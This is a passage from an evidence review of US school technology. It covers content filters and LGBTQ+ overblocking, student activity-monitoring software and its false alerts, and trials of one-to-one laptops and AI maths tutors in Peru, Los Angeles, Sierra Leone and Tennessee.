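The penalty also can't explain why districts differ so much. Seattle uses Securly but leaves the "sexual content" category open, and Forsyth County in Georgia has no block category for LGBTQ+ material. Rockwood is subject to the same federal law, but its policy is to block first and unblock only for a compelling reason. Its filter blocked almost 50 sites labelled "human sexuality", none of which hosted pornographic images. High school pupils could reach some of these, including The Trevor Project, a suicide prevention service for LGBTQ+ young people, but younger pupils could not. The lopsided penalty makes wide blocking the safe choice for an administrator, and local opinion and habit probably determine how much each district blocks.

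### The Camdenton case

Camdenton, another Missouri district, used a free product called URL Blacklist and blocked its "sexuality" category. In *PFLAG v. Camdenton R-III School District* (2012), a federal district court found that URL Blacklist had drawn on DMOZ, a volunteer-run directory of good informational websites. DMOZ kept one list of sites about sexuality and a separate one for gay, lesbian and bisexual topics, including history, law and religion. URL Blacklist put over 99% of both lists into "sexuality". It generally put sites hostile to gay people under "religion", which Camdenton did not block.

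A pupil could therefore read one side of an argument and not the other. Schools have wide discretion over which subjects to exclude from a library, but the First Amendment does not allow them to suppress one viewpoint on a subject they otherwise permit. Judge Nanette Laughrey also found that the district had intended the result. The ACLU had written to the district twice to explain the problem, and the district had unblocked the four sites named in the letters but kept the category blocked.

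Camdenton answered that pupils could ask for a site to be unblocked. In five or six years it had received about 2,000 requests, granted around 80% and replied within 24 hours. Few districts today could match that record, but the judge found the request system inadequate because only pupils looking for one viewpoint had to wait a day and risk being identified. The request form also encouraged them to enter a username based on their real name. One student said in an affidavit that she was afraid a request would lead to more taunting.

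The court also heard that URL Blacklist was bad at the blocking the law required. In a test of 500 sexually explicit sites, it missed 30%, while CIPAFilter, a competing school filter, missed 3.2%. The person who ran the test had developed CIPAFilter, so the test may overstate the gap. The court also heard that five filters designed for schools had blocked none of 41 supportive sites that URL Blacklist blocked. In the JAMA study, a stricter setting gave a little more protection but caused many more errors. Camdenton, however, could have missed fewer explicit sites and blocked fewer harmless ones by switching to a better filter.

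Judge Laughrey gave the district 30 days to stop using the filter as configured. The order was a preliminary injunction, based on what the plaintiffs were likely to prove, and no trial tested the findings. The following month Camdenton agreed to stop blocking the sites, accept 18 months of monitoring and pay $125,000 in legal fees and costs, according to the ACLU's case page, *PFLAG v. Camdenton R-III School District*.

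The ACLU's wider campaign, "Don't Filter Me", had more reach than the lawsuit. The ACLU reported that at least 96 schools had stopped blocking such sites by October 2011. The campaign also approached filter companies, which could fix the problem for many schools at once. Lightspeed dropped a category called "education.lifestyles" and moved its sites into neutral ones such as history and politics. According to the ACLU, many schools had turned that category on because they mistakenly believed it blocked explicit material. A vice president at Fortiguard told eSchool News in *Companies respond to ACLU's 'Don't Filter Me' campaign* (2011) that he had not known until the campaign that his company's "Homosexuality" category blocked supportive content, and promised to change it. The ACLU found that other companies only rewrote their category descriptions to clarify that schools could block pornography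 without the category.

Much of this did not last or did not spread. In 2024 The Markup found that Securly and ContentKeeper, the filter Rockwood uses, still had categories that included LGBTQ+ sites. Rockwood's chief information officer had not heard of the Camdenton case. A ruling against one district changes little in a country with more than 13,000 districts, and most families cannot afford to sue.

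### Have filters improved?

Scott Hansen, Manatee County's chief technology officer, has worked in school technology since before CIPA. He told The Markup that early filters "were all terrible" but that the most widely used ones now categorise the web well, and that few teachers ask for sites to be unblocked. This is plausible, because companies have had two decades to correct their lists and an officer who deals with complaints every day is well placed to notice a change.

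A small number of complaints is weak evidence that a filter makes few errors. Many of the students and teachers whom The Markup interviewed had resigned themselves to the blocks, and some students did not know they could ask for a change. Labeling a site more accurately also doesn't help if the district blocks every site with that label. The Markup reported that a student in Northern California who was researching LGBTQ+ rights could not open an article in Slate because the school blocked the entire news site, which the filter may have classified correctly.

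Surveys can't show whether the company mislabelled a page or the district chose to exclude it, because a pupil who sees a block notice can't tell. To find out, someone would need to repeat EFF's test with current products and real district settings. Even in Forsyth County, which blocks relatively few categories, the filter stopped YouTube videos about Picasso, a physics lesson and children's songs about the days of the week.

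### Reducing the errors

The evidence for remedies comes from how filters have failed, not from trials comparing designs. It supports narrow defaults most strongly. A district could begin with the categories closest to CIPA's definitions and require a stated reason for each one it adds, which reverses Rockwood's policy. In the 2002 figures, the loosest setting blocked four percentage points less pornography than the strictest, and about 130 fewer of the 586 health sites. A school could still block games during lessons, but it would do so openly. Narrow defaults won't correct mislabelled pages, so a district also needs a good product and a way to appeal.

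Only three of The Markup's 16 districts let students ask directly for a site to be unblocked. Three more accepted requests through teachers, and ten had no route for students. Camdenton's experience suggests that appeals can restore access to many sites, since its own staff agreed that roughly 1,600 blocks should go. A high approval rate is a sign that the defaults are too wide, although a rate of 80% does not mean that 80% of all blocks were wrong, because people mostly ask for sites they expect to get. A district that tracked its approval rate could use it to find which blocked categories to drop.

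Teachers need to be able to lift a block on the spot, because a reply within 24 hours is too late when links fail at the start of a lesson. CIPA does not prevent this for sites outside its three categories of image. Pupils should be able to request access without giving their names, for the reason the Camdenton student gave. It should also be possible to request that a whole category be unblocked. In Katy, Texas, Cameron Samuels first ran into blocks on LGBTQ+ sites as a ninth grader and won a ruling from the school board only as a senior, but the ruling opened the entire "human sexuality" category to high school pupils.

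Pupils can't appeal against blocks they don't know about, which is the main argument for publishing block lists. In 2024, 15% of parents said their school had asked for their views on what to filter, down from 27% a year earlier, according to Laird and colleagues. Districts that refuse to release records usually cite cybersecurity, yet eight districts gave The Markup the addresses of blocked sites. Publishing everything would give curious teenagers a directory of pornographic sites, so a district could withhold that category and publish the others, along with its manual exceptions and the number of appeals it granted.

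The FCC could make this a condition of E-Rate funding, which would give districts a reason to care about blocking too much. In 2001 it declined to require counts of filtering errors. In June 2026 it was preparing a full review of the programme, according to THE Journal's *FCC to Conduct 'Top-to-Bottom' Review of E-Rate Program* (2026).

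## Did monitoring students' online activity make them safer?

Activity monitoring software alerts an adult when something a pupil searches for or writes looks dangerous, whereas a web filter blocks pages. School staff can describe pupils whom an alert may have saved. But no independent study has shown that the software reduces suicide or violence, and hardly anyone has checked how often its alerts are right.

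### What CIPA's monitoring clause requires

Many districts use monitoring software to try to comply with CIPA, according to *GoGuardian*, an EFF report by Maass, Barnett and Kelley on one of the most common products. The internet safety policy that CIPA requires must provide for monitoring, but the Act doesn't specify a method, so a teacher walking round a computer room could reasonably count. The Act also contains a disclaimer that nothing in it requires tracking the internet use of any identifiable child or adult, which is what this software does.

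CIPA therefore neither requires nor forbids monitoring software, and districts have bought it mainly for other reasons. Demand rose during the pandemic, when nearly every child received a school device and schools were worried about mental health and shootings. Schools also worry about blame and, as with filters, have more to fear from missing a danger than from flagging a harmless essay. Jeff Patterson, chief executive of Gaggle, which monitors about six million pupils, told reporters that if a pupil makes a threat on a school device, "the school's going to be held liable".

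### How an alert reaches an adult

O'Daffer, Liu and Bloss (2025), in *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth*, analysed the websites of 14 companies that sell monitoring to American schools. Twelve offered to scan pupils' communications, such as emails and documents, and 11 offered to scan their web browsing. Twelve monitored pupils at any hour, wherever they were. Thirteen covered school-issued devices, and five also covered at least some activity on pupils' own computers and phones. Gaggle, for example, scans whatever a pupil does while logged in to a school account, even on a personal laptop.

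The simplest way to raise an alert is to match words against a list. One GoGuardian feature looks for listed words in the source code of each page a pupil visits, including text the pupil can't see. It flagged the Texas driver's handbook because the handbook mentions cocaine, and the Book of Genesis because it describes Adam and Eve as naked. Other tools use machine learning to judge context. Maass and colleagues found that most of the flagged pages they studied were harmless and that many flags came from pupils looking for video games. But most of the flags came from a tool meant to catch explicit and other unsuitable web pages, so they don't show how well GoGuardian's separate suicide-prevention product, Beacon, detects a pupil in crisis.

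Some companies have staff check alerts before schools see them. Gaggle's software sends a screenshot to the company's reviewers, who alert the school if they think the problem may be serious and call if the danger seems imminent. If nobody at the school answers, Gaggle may ask the police to check on the child. O'Daffer and colleagues found that only six of the 14 companies reported having human reviewers. They listed Gaggle among those without any, but reporters found that it has them. Their count, which relied on company websites, therefore probably understates how common human review is.

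The school then decides what to do. In EdTech Magazine's *How Digital Monitoring Became One School District's Warning System* (2025), an official from Littleton, Colorado, says the district employs a full-time technician to review every alert, and that staff typically pull a pupil out of class within 30 to 45 minutes. Few districts have such a technician. *Schools Let AI Spy on Kids with Hopes of Preventing Suicide* (2024), an essay by RAND researchers for Time magazine, reports that many schools automatically send suicide alerts to the police on weekends and holidays, when no staff are available to read them.

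### Why most alerts can be false

Filters block mostly harmless pages because harmful ones are rare, and false alerts are an even bigger problem because crises are rarer still. In a hypothetical district of 10,000 pupils, 20 are in crisis. Software that flags 80% of those 20 and 2% of everyone else would produce 16 true alerts and about 200 false ones (2% of 9,980), so roughly one alert in 13 would be right. It would also miss four pupils in crisis.

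If the false-alarm rate fell tenfold, to 0.2%, there would be about 20 false alerts, and 44% of all alerts would be correct. Counsellors would have 36 pupils to see instead of 216. The software would still miss four pupils, and would probably miss more if the company cut false alarms by making it less sensitive.

The result also depends on what the software is meant to find. Burke, Bettis and colleagues report in *Exploring Parents’ Immediate Reactions to Digital Suicide Risk Alerts* (2025) that about 20% of American high school students say they have seriously considered suicide. If the hypothetical district had only high schools and counted all of those students as true cases, most alerts would be right.

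| Hypothetical district of 10,000 pupils | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 in crisis, 2% false-alarm rate | 16 | 200 | 7% |
| 20 in crisis, 0.2% false-alarm rate | 16 | 20 | 44% |
| 2,000 have seriously considered suicide, 2% false-alarm rate | 1,600 | 160 | 91% |

In the last case the district would have more than 1,700 pupils to help, and a shortage of counsellors would be a bigger problem than false alarms. Benjamin Boudreaux, an AI ethics researcher at RAND, told reporters that without enough counsellors "issuing more alerts is not actually going to improve suicide prevention".

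Nobody knows which row is closest to reality. The RAND researchers wrote in 2024 that no study had checked whether flagged pupils were really at risk, or counted the at-risk pupils the software missed.

### What districts have counted

The best public figures on false alarms come from Lawrence, Kansas. The monitoring software Gaggle sent the district more than 1,200 alerts in ten months, and school officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, according to *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025), an Associated Press analysis of the district's records. More than 200 of the false alarms came from homework. Photography students were called to the principal's office because Gaggle had flagged their pictures as possible nudity. The software had deleted the pictures from their school accounts, so some students had to use their own backup copies to prove it wrong.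 The district later adjusted the settings.

That leaves more than 400 alerts that officials took seriously, a much better ratio than in the first row of the table. One reason is that Gaggle's reviewers had already removed some false alarms. Another is that officials counted any alert that raised a concern, not only those that pointed to a crisis. Officials made these judgements themselves, and the figures don't show what happened to the pupils afterwards.

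*Why does my boyfriend hit me?* (Bryan and Lurye, 2025), a joint investigation by the Seattle Times and the Associated Press, reported that the monitoring software Gaggle flagged nearly 2,200 pupils in Vancouver, Washington, about 10% of enrolment, in the year to October 2024. At one arts school, it flagged about one in four. Many alerts were serious, but others were triggered by a goofy chat between friends or an essay about the importance of consent.

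Alert counts elsewhere vary so widely that they probably reflect the product and its settings more than the pupils. Littleton can receive more than 2,000 alerts in an average week, of which several hundred need follow-up. Suicide alerts there jumped when classes read *Romeo and Juliet*. The Pitch's *Some Missouri schools use AI, digital tools to prevent suicides* reports that New Franklin, a Missouri district that uses a free product called Bark, has generated hundreds of thousands of alerts since 2022, which works out to at least 500 for each of its about 400 pupils.

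### Have alerts prevented deaths?

The main independent review is RAND's *Artificial Intelligence-Based Student Activity Monitoring for Suicide Risk* (Ayer, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2023), which drew on existing research and interviews with school staff, parents and others. The researchers found only "scant evidence" of either benefits or risks, and no research that had comprehensively examined how the software affects suicide prevention. Because the question had been studied so little, these findings don't show that the software fails. According to K-12 Dive, staff and health care providers also told the researchers that the software had identified pupils at imminent risk whom the school's other programmes would have missed.

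Companies claim much more. GoGuardian (2025) announced that Beacon had "prevented an estimated 18,623 students from physical harm" since March 2020. According to the announcement's footnote, this is the number of at-risk pupils Beacon alerted schools about up to July 2024. It equals the number protected from harm only if every alert was right, every flagged pupil would otherwise have come to harm, and the school's response prevented it every time. The second assumption is clearly wrong, since about 9% of high school students report a past suicide attempt, less than half the share who have seriously considered it. *What Do We Know About the Edtech Services That Watch Students?* (Mollenkamp, 2025) reports that other companies' claims to have saved thousands of lives also rest on internal data about alerts. None of these counts includes a comparison group of unmonitored pupils, so they can't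 show how many flagged pupils would have been safe anyway.

One study has a comparison group. *A National Evaluation of GoGuardian Beacon and Youth Suicide Trends*, a 2025 preprint, compared 65 US counties that had sustained Beacon use with 1,236 others. Youth suicide rates were similar in both groups before the pandemic, but in 2021 and 2022 the average rate was 26.4% lower in the Beacon counties. The difference remained after adjusting for population and region. This is the best evidence in the software's favour, but according to the preprint's abstract, it supports only limited conclusions about cause.

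There are several reasons to doubt that Beacon caused the whole difference. Counties that bought the software and kept using it may have hired counsellors or started other prevention work at the same time. The pandemic may also have affected the two groups of counties differently. Some young people in a county attend schools that don't use Beacon, so the effect on monitored pupils would have to be larger than the county figure. If half of a county's young people attended Beacon schools, for example, the software would need to have cut suicides among them by about 53%. GoGuardian (2025) wrote "We analyzed" when describing the research, which suggests that the company did the analysis or took part in it. Wolf and colleagues found that developers' own studies of education programmes tend to show larger effects. No independent team appears to have repeated the analysis.

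Individual districts have also reported fewer deaths. Neosho, Missouri, averaged two student suicides a year before it adopted Beacon in 2020 and had none in the following four years. If the underlying rate had stayed at two a year, four years without a death would be extremely unlikely, so something probably changed. But the district had set up a communitywide mental health task force, and Tracy Clements, the district's former director of counselling, doesn't give the software full credit. Districts are also most likely to buy such software after an unusually bad period, when deaths would tend to fall anyway.

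Littleton had six student suicides in a four-year period and has had two since the pandemic. If the two periods were equally long and the risk had not changed, chance alone would produce a drop at least that large about one time in seven. A Littleton official says the drop can't be attributed to any single factor.

### The counsellors' case

Counsellors who use the software mostly defend it with individual cases, some of them hard to dismiss. Clements was sceptical of Beacon until an alert reported that a pupil had searched for how much of a medicine would kill someone. Unable to reach the parents, Clements drove to the pupil's home and found pills and a glass of water on the kitchen table. In Littleton, staff found a goodbye note that a pupil had scheduled to send at 3:30 p.m., after leaving school, and got the pupil help before the end of the day.

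False alarms can still be useful, according to Chele Pierce, a counsellor at a Vancouver high school. She told reporters that an alert gives her the chance to meet a student she may not have met before and "build that relationship". A pupil who wrote a violent story may be fine, but will then know a counsellor if something does go wrong. Another Vancouver counsellor said families often don't know their child is struggling until the school calls.

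No one has tested whether these conversations help. Burke, Bettis and colleagues surveyed 217 parents who had received a suicide alert from an app that monitors children's phones at home. About 72% said the alert had brought them closer to their child, and 32% had not known that their child might be at risk. But the researchers excluded parents who were not worried by the alert, so the survey provides little evidence about false alarms.

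The argument also depends on having enough staff. A half-hour conversation with each of Vancouver's 2,200 flagged pupils would take 1,100 hours, most of one counsellor's school year. The district pays Gaggle $328,036 over three years, roughly the cost of one extra counsellor. The strongest argument for the software is that one more counsellor could not watch over some 22,000 pupils. But a district that buys it without adding staff may find more pupils in distress than its staff can help.

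### When an alert does harm

A mistaken alert does little harm if it leads to a talk with a counsellor, but much more if it leads to the police. In 2023 a 13-year-old in Tennessee joked in a school chat about killing "all the Mexico's" after friends teased her by calling her Mexican. Gaggle, the school's monitoring software, flagged the message, and the police arrested her that morning. Her mother says that officers strip-searched her and that she spent the night in a cell. A court later ordered eight weeks of house arrest. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, said the school had not used the software as intended, but Tennessee law required schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police. In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations for psychiatric evaluation. Some of those pupils may have needed emergency care,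 but the figures don't show how many.

The software also stores children's private writing. When the Seattle Times and Associated Press asked the Vancouver school district what kinds of content Gaggle flagged, staff sent records with links to its screenshots, not realising that anyone with a link could open them. The reporters gained access to almost 3,500 unredacted documents in which pupils had written about depression, suicide, addiction and eating disorders. Gaggle now requires a login, but only after 72 hours, so that emergency contacts can open alerts quickly on their phones at night. That is a reasonable concern, but it leaves the newest alerts open to anyone with the link.

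Monitoring can also make pupils hide the signs adults look for. A student in Owasso, Oklahoma, told reporters that after learning about Gaggle she stopped searching for anything personal on her school laptop, including questions about her period. A Vancouver counsellor said Gaggle was good at catching self-harm but that students "find a workaround once they know". Durham, North Carolina, dropped the software in 2023, partly because it might damage pupils' relationships with adults, although most staff in its pilot had found it helpful.

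### Testing the software

The most encouraging results come from a programme that combined monitoring with support. *Social Media Surveillance in Schools* (Burke and Bloss, 2020) cites a University of Chicago study of city schools where officials monitored pupils' social media and gave targeted support. Pupils in the programme had a lower risk of exposure to shootings outside school, fewer suspensions and better attendance. The study doesn't show how much of this came from the monitoring, because the support might have worked just as well if teachers had chosen who received it.

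A district could compare the software with counselling by using a lottery to give some schools the software and others the same money for counselling. Suicides are too rare for such a trial to detect a difference, so it would have to measure something more common, such as how many pupils in serious distress received care. As a simpler first step, RAND recommended recording what happens to each pupil after an alert. Owasso has used Gaggle since 2016 but does not track measures of whether it works.

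## Did giving every pupil a device improve learning?

Peru gave laptops to every pupil in hundreds of rural primary schools, and researchers who followed the schools for ten years found no improvement in learning. The evidence on this policy is much better than the evidence on filters or monitoring software, because a lottery decided which schools got laptops. Later trials of learning software, including AI tutors, have found gains, mostly where schools set aside lesson time for the software and adults made sure pupils used it.

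### One Laptop per Child in Peru

One-to-one programmes give each pupil a laptop or tablet. The best known is One Laptop per Child, which a team at the MIT Media Lab announced in 2005. The team promised a "$100 laptop" for children in poor countries, but governments paid about $200. Peru received the most laptops, about 902,000, for roughly $180 million. Each laptop cost about two-fifths of Peru's annual spending per primary pupil.

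The laptop, called the XO, came with 39 applications and about 200 e-books. Peru's government sent it first to the poorest regions and supplied solar panels to schools without electricity. Hardly any of these schools had internet access.

The government used a lottery to choose which rural primary schools would get laptops in 2009. An early study found no effect on test scores or enrolment after 15 months, but teachers may need years to learn to teach with a new tool. *Laptops in the long run* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2025) therefore used national records up to 2019 to compare a different set of schools from the same lottery, 296 that won laptops and 235 that did not.

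The government delivered the laptops it had promised, and by the end of 2009 the winning schools had about one per pupil. It later sent some to the other schools, which had about 0.4 per pupil by 2019. This narrowed the gap between the two groups, but *The Effects of the One Laptop per Child Program in Peru* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2026) reports that the results also hold for the early years, when the gap was widest.

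On national second-grade exams from 2009 to 2016, pupils in laptop schools did no better than pupils in other schools. The estimates rule out a gain of more than 0.05 standard deviations, and Kraft calls effects below that size small. Results did not improve over time either, though one would expect them to if teachers were gradually learning to use the laptops. Because second graders had had the laptops for two years at most, the researchers also looked at older pupils. They found no gains on fourth- and eighth-grade exams or on their own tests of fifth and sixth graders.

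In the trial, schools without the laptops improved just as much as schools with them. Without the lottery, the programme might have looked like a success, because the share of second graders across Peru who met the national maths standard rose from 14% in 2009 to 34% in 2016.

The laptops also had no significant effect on whether pupils finished primary or secondary school or enrolled in university. Only about 6% of pupils in the comparison schools went straight to university, so the trial could have missed a modest change in university enrollment.

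The clearest benefit was in computer skills. A 2013 survey of 140 of the schools found that pupils in laptop schools scored 0.40 standard deviations higher on a test of using the XO laptop. They were only slightly better with ordinary computers and no better at using the internet. There was no significant improvement in an index of cognitive skills that combined tests of reasoning, vocabulary and processing speed.

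### Did the laptops delay pupils?

An earlier version of the same study, the working paper *Laptops in the Long-Run* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2024), found that pupils in laptop schools were less likely to finish each level of school on time. The gap was 2.2 percentage points for primary school, which about 70% of pupils in the other schools finished on time, and 3.1 points for secondary school. A policy brief, *Do Children Benefit from Personal Laptops in the Long Run?* (Beuermann, Cristia and colleagues, 2025), repeated both figures. The published article reports no significant effect on completing either level.

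The researchers changed how they adjusted for testing many outcomes at once, but they had not found an error. In their 2026 summary, the estimate for finishing primary school on time is 2.1 points, almost the same as before.

Researchers usually call a result significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. A team that tests seven unrelated outcomes by that standard has about a 30% chance of finding at least one significant result even if the programme did nothing. The 2024 paper tested seven measures of school completion and university entry, as well as six sets of exam scores. After a standard correction for testing many outcomes, the delays were no longer significant. The paper included this result and advised caution, but its abstract reported the delays without the warning.

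For the later version, the researchers combined their results into two measures, average exam performance and years of schooling completed, according to their VoxDev article, *One Laptop per Child* (2025). Both estimated effects were slightly negative and not statistically significant. The trial therefore did not show that laptops delayed pupils, but it did not rule out a small delay.

The published version still reports a related result, but in weaker form. Each year about 87% of pupils in the comparison schools moved up a grade, one percentage point more than in the laptop schools. That difference is statistically significant on its own, but barely significant at the 10% level once the researchers correct for multiple outcomes.

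Governments have kept buying devices. During the pandemic, Peru gave out about a million tablets, Kenya 1.2 million, and the Dominican Republic 1.5 million devices. School closures gave these governments a reason that the rural laptop programme lacked, because a child whose school has closed may have no lessons at all without a device. But the Peruvian trial gives them little reason to expect the same devices to raise scores once classrooms reopen.

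### The Los Angeles iPads

The purchase went roughly to plan in Peru but went wrong in Los Angeles. In 2013 the city's school district, the second largest in the United States, set out to give an iPad to each of its pupils, who numbered about 650,000. The estimated cost, including network upgrades, was more than $1 billion (Molnar, 2017, *Feds Drop Investigation Into Los Angeles District Over $1 Billion iPad Purchase*).

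The iPads came with a digital maths and English curriculum from the publisher Pearson. The district paid $768 for each of the first 30,000 iPads, of which $150 to $300 went to Pearson. At first, the curriculum contained only a few sample lessons per grade. Officials could not immediately say how much they had paid for it, or whether the district owned it or had only licensed it for a limited time.

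Problems began within weeks. *Evaluation of the Common Core Technology Project* (Margolin, Haynes and colleagues, 2014), the first report of an independent evaluation, reports that 185 pupils' iPads at three high schools lost their management software, which let the pupils avoid the web filter. The district took back the iPads at those schools and told other schools to keep theirs on campus.

In May 2014 the evaluators visited 245 classrooms, about four-fifths of them in schools that had received iPads, and saw the Pearson curriculum in use in one classroom. Staff told them parts of the curriculum were missing, logging in was difficult and the app took too long to download.

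This was harder to fix because the district paid for the iPads with bonds meant for school construction, and the committee overseeing the bonds said the money could not be spent on textbooks or teacher training. The district added money from its general budget in 2014.

The contract collapsed that summer. Local media published emails showing that the superintendent, John Deasy, and a deputy had been in touch with Apple and Pearson before the district awarded the contract. According to LAist, a local news site, officials had shared details of the programme before they invited bids. Deasy denied any wrongdoing and resigned in October 2014. The FBI took 20 boxes of evidence, but federal prosecutors closed the case in 2017 without bringing charges. An internal review had questioned the choice of a single device for the whole district, but found many of the officials' decisions reasonable given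 the project's size and deadlines.

By April 2015 the district had paid Apple almost $73.7 million for 120,400 iPads (Molnar, 2015, *L.A. Demands Refund for iPad-Based Curricula*). Pearson later agreed to pay back $6.45 million.

Twenty-seven schools had iPads for their teachers but none for their pupils, because the district stopped buying them before those schools' turn came. *Evaluation of LAUSD's Instructional Technology Initiative* (Margolin, Heppen and colleagues, 2015), the evaluators' second report, describes steady progress on wireless networks, training and technical support. The evaluators had planned to study early results for pupils but dropped this because the programme kept changing. Their reports therefore show how the iPads were used but not whether pupils learned more.

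### Why the devices changed so little

Teachers in both places made little use of the devices for teaching. In Peru, teachers in laptop schools reported using computers in class only 0.8 hours a week more than the 3.7 hours reported by teachers in other schools, a difference that could be due to chance. Teachers in laptop schools were supposed to get 40 hours of training and were much more likely than the others to have had some, but they scored no better on tests of digital skills.

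In Los Angeles, the iPads given to pupils often added little to lessons. About 82% of them connected to the district's network during one month in spring 2014, but evaluators saw iPads in use in only 48% of the classrooms they visited in programme schools. When teachers used technology with the whole class, they mostly projected a worksheet or writing prompt, which they could have done with an overhead projector. A year later, the evaluators saw more use of technology but no real change in how teachers used it.

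Both programmes gave teachers little teaching material. The Los Angeles curriculum was incomplete. The XO's applications included a calculator, Tetris, music tools and sections of Wikipedia, but no lessons that followed the Peruvian curriculum week by week. A teacher who wanted to use the laptop for fractions would have had to plan the lesson from scratch.

A device can also take time away from more useful activities. Pupils in Peru's laptop schools were 14 percentage points more likely to have used a computer at school for entertainment in the previous week, and their use for schoolwork did not rise significantly. In Los Angeles middle and high schools, more than 60% of the apps pupils downloaded had no academic purpose. This figure overstates how much they played, because the iPads already had up to 27 educational apps installed. Belo and colleagues suspected a similar distraction in Portuguese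 schools that allowed YouTube.

The number of laptops in Peru's laptop schools began to fall in 2014 as some broke or were lost, and a ministry that buys devices only once will see its programme shrink within a few years. But these losses do not explain the trial's result, because scores did not rise in the first years either, when almost every pupil had a laptop.

The lack of internet access may matter more. *Dynamic Impacts of School-Based Internet Access on Student Learning* (Lakdawala, Nakasone and Kho, 2023) studied Peruvian primary schools that went online at different times. Second graders' scores had risen by only 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations a year after schools connected, but by 0.06 to 0.11 after five years. Schools weren't connected in random order, so those that went online early may have differed in other ways. Still, the result suggests schools can learn to use technology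 over time if it gives them access to enough material.

Poverty and isolation could also explain the null result, which would make Peru a poor guide to richer places. Uruguay, a richer country that received 585,000 of the laptops, is the closest comparison here. The economist Maria Lucia Yanguas compared age groups there with more and less exposure to the programme. According to Cueto and colleagues, Yanguas found no effect on enrolling in or finishing high school, or on going to university, but some evidence that students who went on to university shifted from science and technology towards social science. Neither country's results show what laptops do in a wealthy district with fast internet, good software and trained teachers.

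### Software that schools build into lessons

Programmes that first decide what pupils should practise and then choose the technology have a better record. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reviews field experiments on maths practice software and reports gains generally between 0.05 and 0.20 standard deviations, which is modest to large on Kraft's scale. Such software usually gives pupils problems at their own level and tells them at once whether they were right. Gains have been larger where it replaced especially weak teaching.

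Researchers have found some of the largest effects in places with few good teachers. In a trial in eleven schools in Ghana, pupils used Rori, a maths tutor that runs as a WhatsApp chat, in two sessions a week at school. Oreopoulos and Low report that these pupils' maths scores grew by about 0.36 standard deviations more than other pupils' scores. Pupils needed only a phone during the session rather than a laptop each.

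Practice time seems to matter a great deal. In *Teaching Teachers To Use Computer Assisted Learning*, Oreopoulos tested a programme that trained teachers in Arlington, Texas, to use Khan Academy, a free nonprofit site with lessons and exercises. Elementary pupils' scores improved, but middle school pupils' scores stayed the same or fell, which Oreopoulos attributed mainly to their having less time to practise. Oreopoulos concluded that teachers need to set aside at least an hour a week for practice.

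*How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains*, by Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal, reports on a trial in 83 government boarding schools in Uttar Pradesh, India. All the schools had access to Khan Academy, so the trial could test whether extra supervision and support raised the amount and quality of practice. If the schools differed only in support, the gains came from the support rather than from access to the software.

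Beuermann and colleagues, who studied Peru's laptop program, also recommended that governments use software that adapts to each pupil and follows the curriculum. They added that schools could run it in computer labs and might not need to buy a device for every child.

### A teacher-led AI tutor in Sierra Leone

Two trials published in 2026 compared schools' usual maths teaching with lessons that used a chatbot, which can discuss a pupil's mistakes instead of showing hints written in advance. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial with 1,763 pupils in 48 maths classes at 12 junior secondary schools in Sierra Leone. Within each school and grade, the researchers randomly assigned half of the classes to use Guided Learning, a mode of the Gemini chatbot that asks questions and gives hints.

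For eight weeks, the chosen classes used Gemini in two of their four weekly maths lessons. The teacher introduced the topic, pairs of pupils worked on it with Gemini on a shared tablet or computer, and the teacher then led a discussion and summed up. Teachers wrote their own learning objectives and starting questions. All the teachers, including those in the comparison classes, had the same day of training, so training alone can't explain the result.

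Pupils in the Gemini classes gained 0.26 standard deviations more than the others, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. Google estimates that this equals 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress in low- and middle-income countries. That estimate depends as much on how little pupils in those countries usually learn in a year as on the tutor's effect.

To limit bias, the researchers published their plan in advance, and an outside company, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which pupils had used Gemini. But Google, which sells Gemini, ran the trial with a partner, Fab AI. Discounting the gain by the developer effect that Wolf and colleagues measured would leave about 0.15. That correction is crude for a single trial, but even the smaller gain would be respectable for eight weeks.

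The result is also uncertain because there were only 48 classes, and the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.49. According to the AEA RCT Registry, an online record of economists' trials, 1,637 pupils took the final test and 1,423 had complete records, about four-fifths of those who enrolled.

Pupils who were already good at maths gained most. Google's estimates imply a gain of about 0.45 for a pupil who started one standard deviation above average and only about 0.06 for one who started one standard deviation below. Google's researchers call the lessons "not a technological fix" and credit the teachers' planning as much as the chatbot. The trial can't separate their effects, because the comparison classes had neither Gemini nor the paired activities built around it.

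### A tutor that pupils seldom used in Tennessee

Oreopoulos and Low tested an AI tutor on a larger scale and for much longer. From 2024 to 2026 they worked with 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee, where pupils who are behind in maths attend a daily remedial session of 25 to 40 minutes. In each school they randomly chose one or two of the three grades to spend those sessions on Khan Academy with Khanmigo, its AI tutor, which asks questions and offers hints instead of giving answers. The other grades kept their usual remedial lessons, which in 14 of the 18 schools already included some practice software.

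The programme raised maths scores by about 0.06 standard deviations over a school year, and 0.08 in the second year. Earlier studies of Khan Academy without an AI tutor imply similar gains for each hour of practice. The trial had no group that used Khan Academy alone, so it can't show exactly what the AI tutor, Khanmigo, added, but practice without the tutor could explain the gains.

Records of the pupils' messages suggest why. Almost all tried Khanmigo, but the typical pupil wrote to it on only a third of the days they practised and in 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were one- or two-word answers or clicks on a suggested prompt. Only 14.5% contained a maths question or a step of reasoning. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat, an education news site, that the issue with the chatbot as a tutor is that "most students don't use it that way."

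In his blog post *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, focuses on a higher estimate, a gain of 0.14, which is the researchers' figure for a pupil who took part for a full year. The lower figures include pupils who had caught up and left the remedial class, about 40% of the sample by the last term. A parent deciding whether a child should stay in the programme could reasonably look at 0.14, but a district estimating the benefit of enrolling a group of struggling pupils should look at the lower figures.

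Even these gains are worth having at about $15 per pupil a year. Intensive human tutoring produces gains of about 0.3 but often costs several thousand dollars per pupil. The case for the Tennessee programme is that it gives struggling pupils cheap, regular practice in sessions they already attend, which doesn't depend on the AI.

### What the AI trials add

| Programme | How pupils used it | Gain in maths, in standard deviations |
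|---|---|---|
| Laptops, Peru | Freely, with few planned lessons | None found, at most 0.05 |
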